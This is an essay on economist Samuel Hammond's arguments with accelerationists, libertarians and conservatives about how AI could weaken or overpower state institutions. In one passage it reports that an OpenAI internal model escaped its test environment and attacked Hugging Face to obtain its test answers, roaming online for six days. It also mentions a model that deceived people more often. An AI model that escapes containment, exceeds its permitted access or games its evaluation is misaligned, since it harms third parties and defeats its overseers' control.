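# Samuel Hammond's arguments with accelerationists, libertarians and conservatives about AI

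## Who Samuel Hammond is and whom he argues with

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian-born economist who directs Super Intelligence policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center think tank in Washington with close ties to the technology industry. He writes about what artificial intelligence will do to governments, courts and markets, for FAI and on his blog, Second Best. Most of the people he argues with agree with him about much else. They include technologists who want AI built as fast as possible, libertarians who distrust new regulators, and fellow conservatives who cannot agree on what a Republican government should do. Hammond's central claim is that advanced AI could break the institutions a free society depends on, even if it does exactly what people ask.

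Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human experts in nearly every cognitive field. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. FAI also uses "Super Intelligence", as two words, in a looser sense. It adopted the term when it renamed its AI policy program on November 2, 2026. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond applied it to persistent, goal-directed agents that beat human experts along several dimensions. He counts today's leading models as superintelligent by that standard.

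### Career and change of mind

Hammond studied economics at Saint Mary's University, Carleton and George Mason, and worked for the Canadian government on regional development, according to *Samuel Hammond*, his profile at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). In 2015 he moved to Washington for a graduate fellowship in the technology program of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason. He then joined the Niskanen Center, which he described to the Mercatus Center, in *Sam Hammond on Welfare Reform and Social Insurance*, as a refuge for libertarians who wanted to branch out from orthodoxy. Its founder had done so by taking climate change seriously, while Hammond thought that a welfare state can be efficient and can complement markets. He ran the center's poverty and welfare work, and later all of its social policy, before moving to Lincoln Network, a think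 tank that later renamed itself FAI. Lincoln Network's hiring notice, *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist*, already included the effect of AI on American institutions in his brief. He later became FAI's chief economist and its director of AI policy, the post that turned into his present one.

Hammond's politics were once very different. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays, he recalls that he was an anarchist through his teens. He had come across the economist David Friedman, who argues that private firms could supply law and policing, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence. He saw services such as eBay and Wikipedia, which largely regulate themselves, as proof that the two lines of thought belonged together.

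A thought experiment helped change his mind. In it, central governments vanish and a patchwork of small, voluntary jurisdictions takes their place. Bargaining among them is slow and costly, and any that raises an army can threaten the rest. So they merge with their neighbors, harmonize their laws and sign treaties with their remaining rivals, until large states have formed again. Hammond thinks Europe's principalities and petty kingdoms turned into nation-states in much this way. He concluded that anarchy would not last "absent dramatic technological change". That qualification is important to his later writing because he believes AI is a change of that size.

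Hammond moved away from libertarianism partly because of his reading of history. He argues that in medieval Europe, liberty in its fullest sense was a lord's freedom to govern his own land. Rights for every individual came later, along with states strong enough to collect taxes, staff a bureaucracy and apply impersonal law. He told this story again in *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology. There he says he was "a hardcore libertarian" until he saw that property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom were recent constructions, and that some of them came from the state growing stronger. He now places liberal democracy in what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor, the range in which state and society balance each other.

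Hammond is recalling his own conversion, and people tidy such stories, but his earlier writing supports his account and shows that his views changed before the AI boom. While at Niskanen, he wrote that white nationalism had an unsurprising appeal for libertarians who hate the state. A writer for the libertarian Cato Institute replied, in *Does Liberty Need State*, that the charge was embarrassing to the extent that it was true. In January 2020, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, Hammond wrote in *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"* that his own views had drifted toward the position in the title, which the economist Tyler Cowen had just named. State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, and Cowen's "state capacity libertarians" want free markets together with a strong, competent government. Hammond's view of the state was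 therefore largely formed before he turned to AI.

### Effective accelerationism and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a new movement, "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a utilitarian movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and has put much of both into AI safety. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X and then founded Extropic, a computing startup. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* attributes e/acc's appeal to the dismay some technologists in Silicon Valley felt when, after years of public anger at the industry, their own colleagues called for a pause on AI. Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan took an interest. The movement did not begin as a right-wing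 project. An informal poll found its followers split about evenly between left and right, and they saw their enemies as "decels", people of any party who wanted to slow down.

Two months after the announcement, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second also a pseudonym, set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from what the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation, a process in which matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more of that energy. They infer that the universe favors futures in which matter has become better at this. They see life and evolution as results of this process, and intelligence as a faster version of it, since it lets organisms find resources by recognizing patterns. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence,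 because it steers resources toward whatever is useful to civilization as a whole.

They use this to argue against regulation. By Fisher's theorem of natural selection, the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. They conclude that a civilization should keep its variance high so that it can adapt, by allowing many competing experiments and imposing few rules. In their view, regulators suppress variance to make society easier to control, but fail anyway because their models are too crude, their information is incomplete, and a hierarchy has no protection against corruption at the top. Jezos and bayeslord add two claims that most voters would find harder to accept. They say they have no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence, and they see no need to worry about superior machines that lack consciousness,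 since they expect evolution to put such "zombies" at a disadvantage.

The physics supports less of this than the notes suggest. People cannot derive what they should want from a statistical tendency of matter. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a doctor could refuse to treat cancer because decay is also the will of the universe. This objection does not undermine the case against central control, which rests on older claims about scattered knowledge and brittle hierarchies that don't depend on any view of entropy. The movement's founders also do not reject all safety work. Bayeslord has called alignment research valuable and compared it to reliability engineering.

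Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known statement of this outlook, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on October 16, 2023. Andreessen (2023) argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He says that rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that markets should guide technology because no planner can gather what buyers and sellers know about people's needs. To support his claim that the gains spread widely, he cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. He also argues that workers should not fear machines that outdo them at everything, since under comparative advantage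 even the best producer gains by buying most things from others.

Andreessen is blunter about AI. He argues that slowing it down will cost lives, and that allowing deaths a withheld AI would have prevented "is a form of murder". His manifesto's list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, "tech ethics", "existential risk", monopolies and regulatory capture. The murder charge counts only the deaths caused by slowing AI down. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked about the lives that AI might end, and doubted that anyone serious wanted to slow its use in medicine. Meyer's larger complaint was that Andreessen treats risk management as an enemy of progress when it could help choose the direction progress takes.

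Andreessen lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among his "patron saints", but he doesn't share all their views. In his manifesto, machines work for people, who remain the masters of technology. In the e/acc notes, Jezos and bayeslord look forward to intelligence that leaves the human body behind. An argument against one position may therefore not work against the other.

Hammond argues with Andreessen but shares several of his views. Both men appeal to Hayek, and both side with what the economist Thomas Sowell called the constrained vision, which holds that politics offers trade-offs and no perfect solutions. Andreessen's manifesto also allows for a welfare system funded by markets, an unorthodox position that Hammond had held at Niskanen. Two months before the manifesto appeared, Hammond wrote in the first part of *AI and Leviathan* that he broadly supported Andreessen's vision of the future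 and was not arguing for a pause in AI development. He was worried about the transition to that future.

### The camps on the American right

The tech right, made up of founders and investors allied with the Republican Party, wants Washington to remove obstacles to building AI and keep regulators away from it. Free-market libertarians want no special rules for AI and would leave its problems to competition, contracts and the ordinary courts. Social conservatives and populists want the government to protect children, families and workers from the AI companies, and to check the power of the people who own them. On September 4, 2025, two dozen technology leaders were President Trump's guests at a White House dinner. A few blocks away, at the National Conservatism Conference, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri warned that AI "threatens the common man's liberty" and Trump's former strategist Steve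 Bannon denounced it from the main stage. *The right's looming war over AI*, published in WORLD, describes that day. Its author, Brad Littlejohn, works for the think tank American Compass and sides with those wary of AI. But many populists criticize only the companies' business model or the wish to transcend human nature, and Littlejohn distinguishes both criticisms from an attack on the technology itself.

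Hammond fits none of these camps. He told the Center for Humane Technology that, if he had a magic wand, he would impose more rigorous oversight on the labs building the most powerful AI and remove much of the regulation in most other sectors. Each camp can agree with half of that. In his 2024 theses, which the Foundation for American Innovation also carries, he writes that libertarians, e/accs and Christian conservatives, "whatever their faults", understand AI and government far more realistically than the average progressive does.

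### Two different risks

Hammond has made his case in four main texts. The three parts of "AI and Leviathan" came out in August and September 2023, and "Ninety-five theses on AI" in 2024. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) presents the argument in academic form. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* followed in August 2026. The texts describe two separate dangers, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

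One risk is that AI escapes human control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had broken out of its sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to its test. Hammond reports in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" that the AI agents involved spent six days on the open internet before anyone noticed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control, and treats the July break-in as less serious misbehavior.

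The other danger is that AI does what people ask, and that millions of people giving it orders overwhelm institutions built for a slower world. Hammond's favorite example is a cheap pair of glasses that see through walls and clothing. The glasses work as intended, but everyone ends up wearing them, even people who would prefer a world without them, because each wearer gains by looking and nobody can count on others to abstain. Society then has to give up its old idea of privacy, line its walls and underwear with lead, or set up an authority to inspect everyone's eyewear. In a more immediate example, everyone has an AI lawyer, and lawsuits swamp the courts even though each filing may be valid. Similarly, an AI agent that torments a man's former girlfriend on his orders is aligned, because it does exactly what he asks.

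Hammond thinks people neglect this danger because they focus on a technology's direct harms. Around 2000, he recalls, "internet safety" meant protection from identity theft, cybercrime and the exploitation of children. Few people were preparing for the effect of cheap mass communication on governments, and a decade later it helped bring down several of them in the Arab Spring.

Hammond has become more worried about controlling AI since 2025, while his view of the danger to institutions has stayed roughly the same since 2023. In the 2025 interview he was fairly relaxed about control. He said the largest models were vastly more controllable than those of two or three years before, and that ordinary limits on access would deal with much of the remaining risk. His hosts disagreed, and one of them, Aza Raskin, pointed to a newer OpenAI model that deceived people more often than its predecessors.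 By August 2026 Hammond was comparing the state of alignment to Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. In the theses, he calls the creation of a superintelligence destabilizing "independent of the hardness of alignment", so even a complete technical solution to the control problem would not resolve his concerns about institutions, such as courts receiving more filings than their judges can read.

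The third part of *AI and Leviathan* is a scenario set in the early 2040s, after AI has hollowed out the federal government and private enclaves have taken over most of its work. Engineers in one enclave are about to switch on a superintelligence, though they know the danger, and by then no authority is left that could stop them.

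## The dispute with libertarians: can free institutions survive AGI?

### The libertarian case

The libertarian case against a strong state begins with Hayek's argument that officials lack much of the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is tacit. Workers and shoppers act on this knowledge without being able to write it down, and they reveal it only through the choices they make when they face prices. In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper, the philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib apply this argument to AI. They grant that AI could combine far more data than any human planner, but they doubt that it could replace markets as a way of revealing tacit knowledge.

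Officials also have their own interests. Public choice theory, the economics of political behavior, predicts that companies will work hard to capture the agencies that regulate them. TechFreedom, a libertarian-leaning technology think tank, discussed public choice with Hammond in an interview titled *AI and State Capacity*. Hammond accepts part of the public choice argument. He told the Center for Humane Technology that institutions often fail to adapt because an incumbent blocks the change.

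Another concern is state power itself. Companies that do harm face liability, competition and damage to their reputations, though these checks are imperfect. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that such feedback weakens when a government acts to prevent a catastrophe, and that fear of AI could justify permanent emergency control over computing and research. Government power over AI is already being disputed in court. TechFreedom's *AI and the First Amendment*, written by three of the think tank's staff, argues that the Constitution protects what AI systems write and that Anthropic should win its free-speech lawsuit against the Department of War.

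Libertarians also expect cheap AI to strengthen individuals. Hammond tells the history of this hope with some affection in the second part of *AI and Leviathan*. In 1977 Timothy Leary, the psychologist best known for promoting LSD, told the Libertarian Party's convention that a worldwide computer network would bring a revolution against the established order. Two decades later an online group called the Extropians, which included the economist Robin Hanson, debated superintelligence and the ideal government for Mars. These techno-libertarians expected the internet, AI and digital money to let people govern themselves without a central state. Hammond's own reasoning partly supports them. If people need governments because bargaining with one another is difficult, a technology that makes bargaining easier should let them manage with less government.

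### Why Hammond thinks a weaker state would not make people freer

Hammond starts from the economist Ronald Coase's question of why, if markets work so well, firms hire employees and give them orders instead of buying everything from contractors. Coase answered that using the market involves transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them, and monitoring and enforcing agreements. When those costs are high, it is cheaper to do the work in-house.

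Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. Everyone who breathes could in principle own a share of the air and negotiate with every polluter, but a pollution tax is much easier to run. On this view, the right size for a government depends on how hard it is to bargain and to monitor people, which depends on technology. The theory can work even if nobody understands it, because bondholders punish wasteful governments, and states that overreach can face revolts or break apart.

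He reads Hayek the same way, arguing that the Hayekian case for limited government is more about knowledge than about morals, so the proper limits can move when it becomes easier to know things. His evidence is a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railroads and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, which let the economists isolate their effect. The bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials.

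That finding seems to imply that AI will enlarge the state rather than shrink it, since AI makes monitoring even cheaper than the telegraph did. Hammond acknowledges this but gives two reasons why liberal states might weaken anyway.

One reason is constitutional. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would let a defendant refuse the test, but it would not restrain most private organizations. Federal law bars employers from compelling polygraph tests, but Hammond expects that ban to become unenforceable once a secret recording of someone's face is enough to detect a lie. The other reason is that private companies adopt AI faster than government does. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose fraud-detection model flagged firms that inspectors confirmed did not exist. The department had no clear process for acting on the warnings, and its follow-up was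 slow and inconsistent.

Neither reason is decisive. Bullock and colleagues also report that employers' restrictions and a lack of training hold back AI in private workplaces, so the gap in adoption may be modest. A government barred from collecting certain data can often buy it from a company instead, as American agencies already do with data brokers. Hammond argues well that monitoring will move into private hands, but his case that the state will lose access to the results is weaker.

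If Hammond is right that the state will recede, libertarians would expect liberty to grow. He disagrees, and uses the narrow corridor to explain why. Switzerland is one of the most decentralized and freest countries in the world, but its 26 cantons operate within a well-built legal order. Afghanistan also has mountains, clans and a weak center, but there, he argues, the lack of order created a "market opportunity" for the Taliban, who supplied security along with religious repression. He quotes Hayek's remark that none of the great British liberals ever made "a complete laissez faire argument". They thought liberty depended on well-constructed institutions.

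Bullock and colleagues add that both the state and the groups that oppose it keep trying to gain power, so a society has to work to stay in the corridor. Industrial democracies did this in the early twentieth century through social insurance and formal collective bargaining, which weakened revolutionary socialism somewhat. AI would strengthen both sides, but not necessarily equally.

### Glasses, taxis and courts

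Hammond expects the X-ray glasses to result in some mixture of lost privacy, lead shielding and government control. But a government able to confiscate the glasses could keep them for itself. Libertarians can instead propose letting property owners ban the glasses at the door, as some comedy clubs already do with phones. Hammond thinks many people would choose that. But enforcing a ban requires searching visitors, and private owners may search people in ways the Constitution forbids to the police.

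Ride-hailing is Hammond's example of a change that has already happened. Cities once licensed taxis partly because passengers could not know whether a driver was safe or a fare was fair. Uber and Lyft matched riders with drivers through phone apps, displayed ratings and set prices by algorithm, so licensing lost much of its purpose. Hammond writes in the third part of *AI and Leviathan* that taxis in New York went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years. He calls this a regime change in miniature, in which authority over the market passed from a public commission to private platforms.

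Authority shifted less than trips did. After the platforms won the market, New York extended its rules to cover them. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses Uber drivers too, and in 2018 the city capped the number of app-based cars and approved a minimum rate of pay for their drivers. This is closer to the adaptation Hammond wants than to the retreat he fears, although the city had several years to respond.

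Courts may have less time. Hammond compares large numbers of AI-written lawsuits to a denial-of-service attack, which brings down a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. He expects regulators to face the same problem.

Easier enforcement has the opposite effect. In his 2024 theses, Hammond notes that legislators wrote existing laws "with the expectation of imperfect enforcement". If police catch one speeding driver in a thousand, a $200 fine averages 20 cents per offense. With perfect detection it averages the full $200, so the law becomes a thousand times harsher without anyone voting to change it. The summary of his February 2026 interview on *ForeCast*, the podcast of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes perfect enforcement of existing law as "effectively totalitarian".

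Hammond therefore predicts both a state overwhelmed by claims and a state capable of total surveillance. The two predictions are compatible because AI makes it easier both to bring a claim against someone and to prove it. Much depends on whether citizens or officials get good tools first. This is one reason he is interested in Estonia, where citizens deal with much of the government through software.

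### The forecast of a techno-feudal America

The third part of *AI and Leviathan*, published in September 2023, describes what Hammond thought would happen if American government barely adapted. He calls the result techno-feudalism and uses the airport as his model. Airports search passengers, scan their faces and charge high prices for food, and people put up with it because they want to fly. He expects more of life to move into places with similarly controlled entry, run by organizations that compete for residents by offering different bundles of rights and services.

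Between 2028 and 2031, AI learns office jobs by watching people do them, and Congress panics but passes little. In the early 2030s regulators lose track of the economy, tax revenue falls, and the courts send more and more disputes to private arbitration, where AI judges can rule in an afternoon. Later in that decade families leave the public schools, and neighborhoods buy drones and run their own surveillance networks. By the 2040s cities have turned themselves into company towns with checkpoints, and few people without private security go outside.

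Hammond's predictions for 2024 to 2027 have a mixed record so far, with a year left to run. He expected the news media and Hollywood to be the first to fight back against AI. The New York Times had sued OpenAI by the end of 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025. He also expected weakly agentic AI systems to leak onto the internet and spread malware, much like the Morris worm that disabled much of the early internet in 1988. OpenAI's runaway model of July 2026 only partly matches this prediction, because it was not spreading from machine to machine.

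Other entries look worse. Hammond compared the economic effect of AI in these years to the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month across the United States. Hammond also predicted a "global rush" to nationalize computing infrastructure, but Washington has not done so, and private companies still own the leading American labs. His prediction that the "vast majority" of online content would be synthetic is hard to score because he doesn't say how to measure it.

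These early entries provide little evidence about the central claim, because Hammond places the swamped courts, the collapse in tax audits and the private cities in the 2030s or later. So far, he has been better at anticipating conflicts over AI than at timing its economic effects.

Some libertarians would find parts of the scenario attractive, such as its competing jurisdictions, private courts and right to leave. TechFreedom's interview with Hammond included the idea of collapse as "a feature, not a bug". But the right to leave is worth much less to people who cannot afford to live in another gated town. In Hammond's scenario, people in the countryside risk raids by militias and drug cartels.

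### The despotic and the absent Leviathan

In their 2025 paper, Bullock and colleagues give equal weight to two opposite dangers, using terms from Acemoglu and Robinson. An "absent Leviathan" is a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. AGI could produce one by giving private groups abilities that overwhelm the authorities. A "despotic Leviathan" is a state strong enough to suppress society, which AGI could produce by letting a government analyze streams of data in real time and predict what individuals will do.

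The paper also gives more space to the hopeful side of Coase's ideas. AI agents could gather information, negotiate and enforce agreements on people's behalf, which might settle some disputes that governments now handle with all-or-nothing rules. Seb Krier, one of Hammond's two co-authors, discusses the promise and limits of this idea in Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. Hammond and his co-authors worry that institutions will change too slowly to make good use of easier bargaining, not that easier bargaining is itself bad.

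By February 2026 Hammond was asking whether twentieth-century social democracy had depended on twentieth-century technology. According to the summary of his Forethought interview, states after AGI may look more like Dubai than Denmark. That model is uncomfortable for a defender of the narrow corridor, because comfort under a rich and competent ruler is not liberty as Hammond defines it when people outside the ruling family have little power to push back. When his host raised the condition of guest workers in the United Arab Emirates, Hammond answered that they were "better than others" and that Qatar was "pretty bad", according to an excerpt that a listener posted on Forethought's page.

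### Would markets and democracy adapt?

Goldstein and Salib make the most systematic case that liberal institutions can cope with AGI. They are answering longtermists, philosophers who study how to make the far future go well, but their reasoning bears directly on Hammond's. They test each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy and find that most still hold with advanced AI, and that several get stronger.

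They start from the same point about transaction costs as Hammond but reach the opposite conclusion. AI should make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and commit to a contract. As these costs approach zero, the Coase theorem predicts that people will bargain their way to efficient outcomes, whoever holds the rights at the start. Pollution and similar problems would then be easier to solve. As a historical warning, they cite Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism but predicted a crisis that liberal societies avoided. Markets raised wages, and democracies built welfare states and broke up Standard Oil.

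Goldstein and Salib's argument is weak on the enforcement of rights, which they mostly take for granted. Coase's theorem describes bargaining between parties who already know what each of them owns and can rely on someone to enforce the deal. Hammond asks whether the courts, tax offices and regulators that enforce the rules will still work. Making contracts cheaper would not ensure that they do.

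The Industrial Revolution doesn't settle the dispute for either side. Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that it was worth having "even with all the calamity that we had to pass through", and he borrows Tyler Cowen's observation that free markets produced the growth that later made bureaucracies and welfare states necessary. Liberalism survived industrialization, but with a much larger state than most liberals of 1850 would have accepted. Goldstein and Salib also say that liberal institutions may need radical updating, for instance because anyone who could copy AI voters could swamp an election. Both sides therefore expect major reform, but they differ over whether existing institutions are likely to carry it out in time. Hammond's case is strongest for the next two decades, which matter less to an argument about the far future.

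Goldstein and Salib's argument is weaker on democracy. They use a model from Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier work in which the rich grant the vote because the poor might otherwise revolt. The rich could break a promise of future welfare payments once the danger had passed, but the vote is hard to take back. If AI soldiers and police made revolt hopeless, elites would lose that reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that the AI agents might have goals of their own and demand a share of power. That might protect the AI agents, but it offers little to ordinary people. In a later conversation with Forethought, the two discussed how loyal AI bureaucrats and armies could make autocracy more competitive by freeing a ruler from the need for human supporters. That would be another route to the despotic Leviathan.

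Hammond overreaches in places too. His 2024 theses hold that explosive growth implies the violation of property rights, which does not follow. Courts could uphold every deed and share certificate while new wealth made most of them nearly worthless by comparison. His own scenario includes a "Great Repricing", in which many assets fall to zero while a handful of companies pass a trillion dollars in value, and this could happen without anyone seizing property.

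### Dean Ball and the state that woke up

A version of this dispute involves Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy at Hammond's own institution, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). Ball is a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and wrote its AI Action Plan. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay on his blog Hyperdimensional, he calls himself a classical liberal and says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". FAI republished the essay's opening on May 5, 2026.

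Ball makes one exception, for catastrophic misuse such as an AI-assisted attack on hospitals or power plants. Here he disagrees with libertarians who rely on liability to keep companies careful. He points out that an attack that did $5 trillion of damage would bankrupt a company worth $800 billion before it could cover the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

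Ball's other motive is fear of the state. He expects national security officials to try to monopolize frontier AI once they understand what it can do, and he thinks libertarians who deny the risks only delay this a little. He would rather define the government's role narrowly in advance, with private institutions standing between the state and the labs. He calls this "sustainable methods of perpetual interference", a phrase he borrows from Cowen.

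Ball and Hammond both worry about a despotic Leviathan, but they disagree about everyday uses of AI. Ball thinks existing law and private problem-solving will handle most of them, although he considers much existing law terrible. Hammond thinks millions of lawful everyday uses could overwhelm the courts. Ball is also concerned about institutions. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), his March conversation with the economist Russ Roberts touched on the fear that AI's greatest powers may arrive when the Republic is least able to govern them.

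Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* cites a passage in which Ball is "intrigued" by the idea that AI might one day perform many of the state's core functions. Compact asks how a classical liberal could be drawn to such a top-down project, and connects it to philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a single decision-making power over the whole world. Ball replied that he does not expect a singleton, and his essay refers to new "architectures" in the plural, which could equally be decentralized. Compact later said it had not meant the piece mainly as a critique of him.

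Its broader point is harder to dismiss. Classical liberals defend free enterprise partly because it makes nearly everyone richer, while some AI leaders now warn that their products could create a permanent underclass. Ball answered that the Industrial Revolution was largely "done to people rather than by them" and still turned out for the better. His answer defends the outcome but concedes that people largely didn't choose it.

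Ball's prediction about the state came true within weeks. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The models returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

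This counts against any simple account of the state's retreat. Hammond can reply that he predicted a clampdown too, since he wrote in 2023 that governments would be tempted to impose one as soon as they saw AI as a threat to their sovereignty. His scenario also includes federal regulation of frontier models, though not before 2028. But a theory that allows for both retreat and clampdown is hard to prove wrong, and Hammond needs to specify when to expect each.

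Washington could act quickly in June because a handful of American companies build the most powerful models, and an order to one of them was enough. It cannot do the same to millions of people who use AI to file lawsuits or run open-weight models on their own machines. This suggests that the state may gain control over the labs while losing control over what everyone else does with the technology. The power to pull a product from the market also does not show much state capacity in Hammond's sense, and a court system that can handle ten times as many cases would be better evidence of it.

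## The dispute with accelerationists: speed, direction and control

### The heirs of the Extropians

Hammond treats effective accelerationism as part of his own intellectual tradition. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan* he calls the movement "the heirs to the Extropians", the techno-libertarians of the 1990s and 2000s. He says he describes his own youth online to establish his "bona fides" with it. The Extropians Hal Finney and Nick Szabo later became pioneers of cryptocurrency, while their fellow Extropians Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom became leading theorists of how a superintelligence could destroy humanity. Accelerationists and the people they deride as doomers therefore both have intellectual roots in the Extropians.

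He also shares much of e/acc's program. In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, his 2024 list of short claims, he writes that people can be accelerationists about housing, transportation, health care and space and still worry about AI. He wants broad deregulation, mainly because it would help markets and governments adapt to new inventions. He also wants government to adopt AI faster, and argued that the Biden administration's extra layers of review for federal agencies raised the risk of "systemic government failure". Hammond wanted people to use existing AI as widely as possible and to be careful about building the next model. A topic heading from his May 2023 conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, describes this as letting a thousand plug-ins bloom for GPT-4, but not for GPT-5. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model, and plug-ins connected it to other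 software.

Some of Hammond's conversations have been with people closer to the movement. In *The Machine Learning Regime Change*, an episode of the podcast From the New World, he and the host, Brian Chau, touched on Chau's interview with Marc Andreessen and on the book *The Network State*. The book is about online communities that acquire territory and seek recognition as countries, which resemble the patchwork of jurisdictions in Hammond's old thought experiment. He has responded to Andreessen's and Guillaume Verdon's ideas in essays and interviews.

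### What delay costs

Andreessen's charge of murder rests on the accelerationist argument that people will die if AI that could save them is delayed. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about six million more deaths. Regulators rarely get blamed for these deaths because nobody can name the victims, but everyone notices when a product regulators approved does harm.

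Like many libertarians, accelerationists think the power to stop AI is more dangerous than AI itself, since an authority that enforced a halt would have to know who owns powerful chips and what runs on them. They add that fear of AI helps incumbents, since a large lab can afford to comply with rules that would put a startup out of business. Some don't even object to AI systems gradually gaining power over human affairs, as long as they gain it through trade and legal rights rather than force.

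Hammond accepts much of this, and he fears a clampdown as much as they do. But he argues that people can use advanced AI to speed up science, cure diseases and develop fusion power "without ever building a unified superintelligence". If he is right, the six million deaths are a reason to hurry with medical AI but have little bearing on whether to build a superintelligence. The accelerationists' argument is much stronger if the cures depend on one. The evidence so far helps both sides. Hammond wrote in November 2026 that leading models make discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, in an afternoon and for a few hundred dollars. So large scientific gains have arrived before any unified superintelligence, but they came from the general-purpose models that the labs are trying to turn into one.

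He is less sympathetic to the claim about incumbents. In the theses he writes that the lobby for acceleration in Washington "vastly outstrips" the lobby for AI safety. He also argues that testing rules for the very largest training runs would not keep out competitors, since the computing power already costs so much.

### Direction and speed

Hammond's main objection to e/acc is that "accelerate" and "decelerate" are a false choice, because they imply that a society can only move faster or slower along a single path. He compares innovation to "a search down branching paths", and thinks humanity's survival probably depends more on which paths it takes than on how fast it moves. The one exception he allows is that speed "collapses our window to shift paths".

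Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and worries about it more than Hammond does, answered the theses one by one and put probabilities on many of them. He agreed that the choice of path matters more than speed, but gave speed a larger role than Hammond did. He argued that speeding up one part of AI tends to speed up the others, and that haste leaves people without the time they need to find out which paths exist. He called acceleration "a useful fake framework", a simplification that still helps people think.

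An accelerationist can object that choosing a direction takes foresight, and Hayek taught both men's readers not to expect that from officials. Regulators who tried to sort good branches of AI research from bad ones in 2015 might well have steered money away from the language models that now write software. Hammond can answer that he wants to single out only the attempt to build a superintelligence and leave the other branches to the market. His position depends on being able to tell that branch from related ones.

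Since 2024 his exception for speed has become more important. In *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators*, an essay FAI published in February 2026, he accuses many observers of "exponential blindness". He cites work by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete reliably, based on how long they take a person. On a simple extrapolation, that length doubles every five to seven months, so it would grow between 11 and 28 times over the two years of a single Congress. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve was about to flatten, and on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the trend. Two models could not settle the matter, because a curve that will flatten later looks exponential until it does, but the mathematical results he pointed to in November suggest that it had not flattened by then. At that pace, a legislature that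 takes two years to agree on a direction has in effect also decided about speed.

Organizers still frame debates around the choice that Hammond calls false. According to Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team*, Hammond joined a panel in Washington on whether society should slow AI down for safety or speed it up for economic and geopolitical advantage. His colleague Blaine Dillingham argued against a pause at a debate in Chicago.

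### What the future is for

Hammond and the accelerationists disagree partly about what would count as a good outcome. Responding to e/acc's argument from physics, Hammond writes in the theses that thermodynamics may well favor futures in which civilization expands, but that this "doesn't preclude futures dominated by unconscious replicators", the "zombies" that Jezos and bayeslord expect evolution to weed out.

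He agrees with them that consciousness does something useful, and he expects certain AI systems to have it. But he suspects that human consciousness depends on scale, so a mind vastly larger than ours might work well without it. Evolution would then do nothing to preserve consciousness, and a civilization could fill the galaxy with activity that nobody experiences. Mowshowitz doubted that making a mind larger would make consciousness inefficient. No theory of consciousness is good enough to settle the question, which is a reason for caution about an irreversible step.

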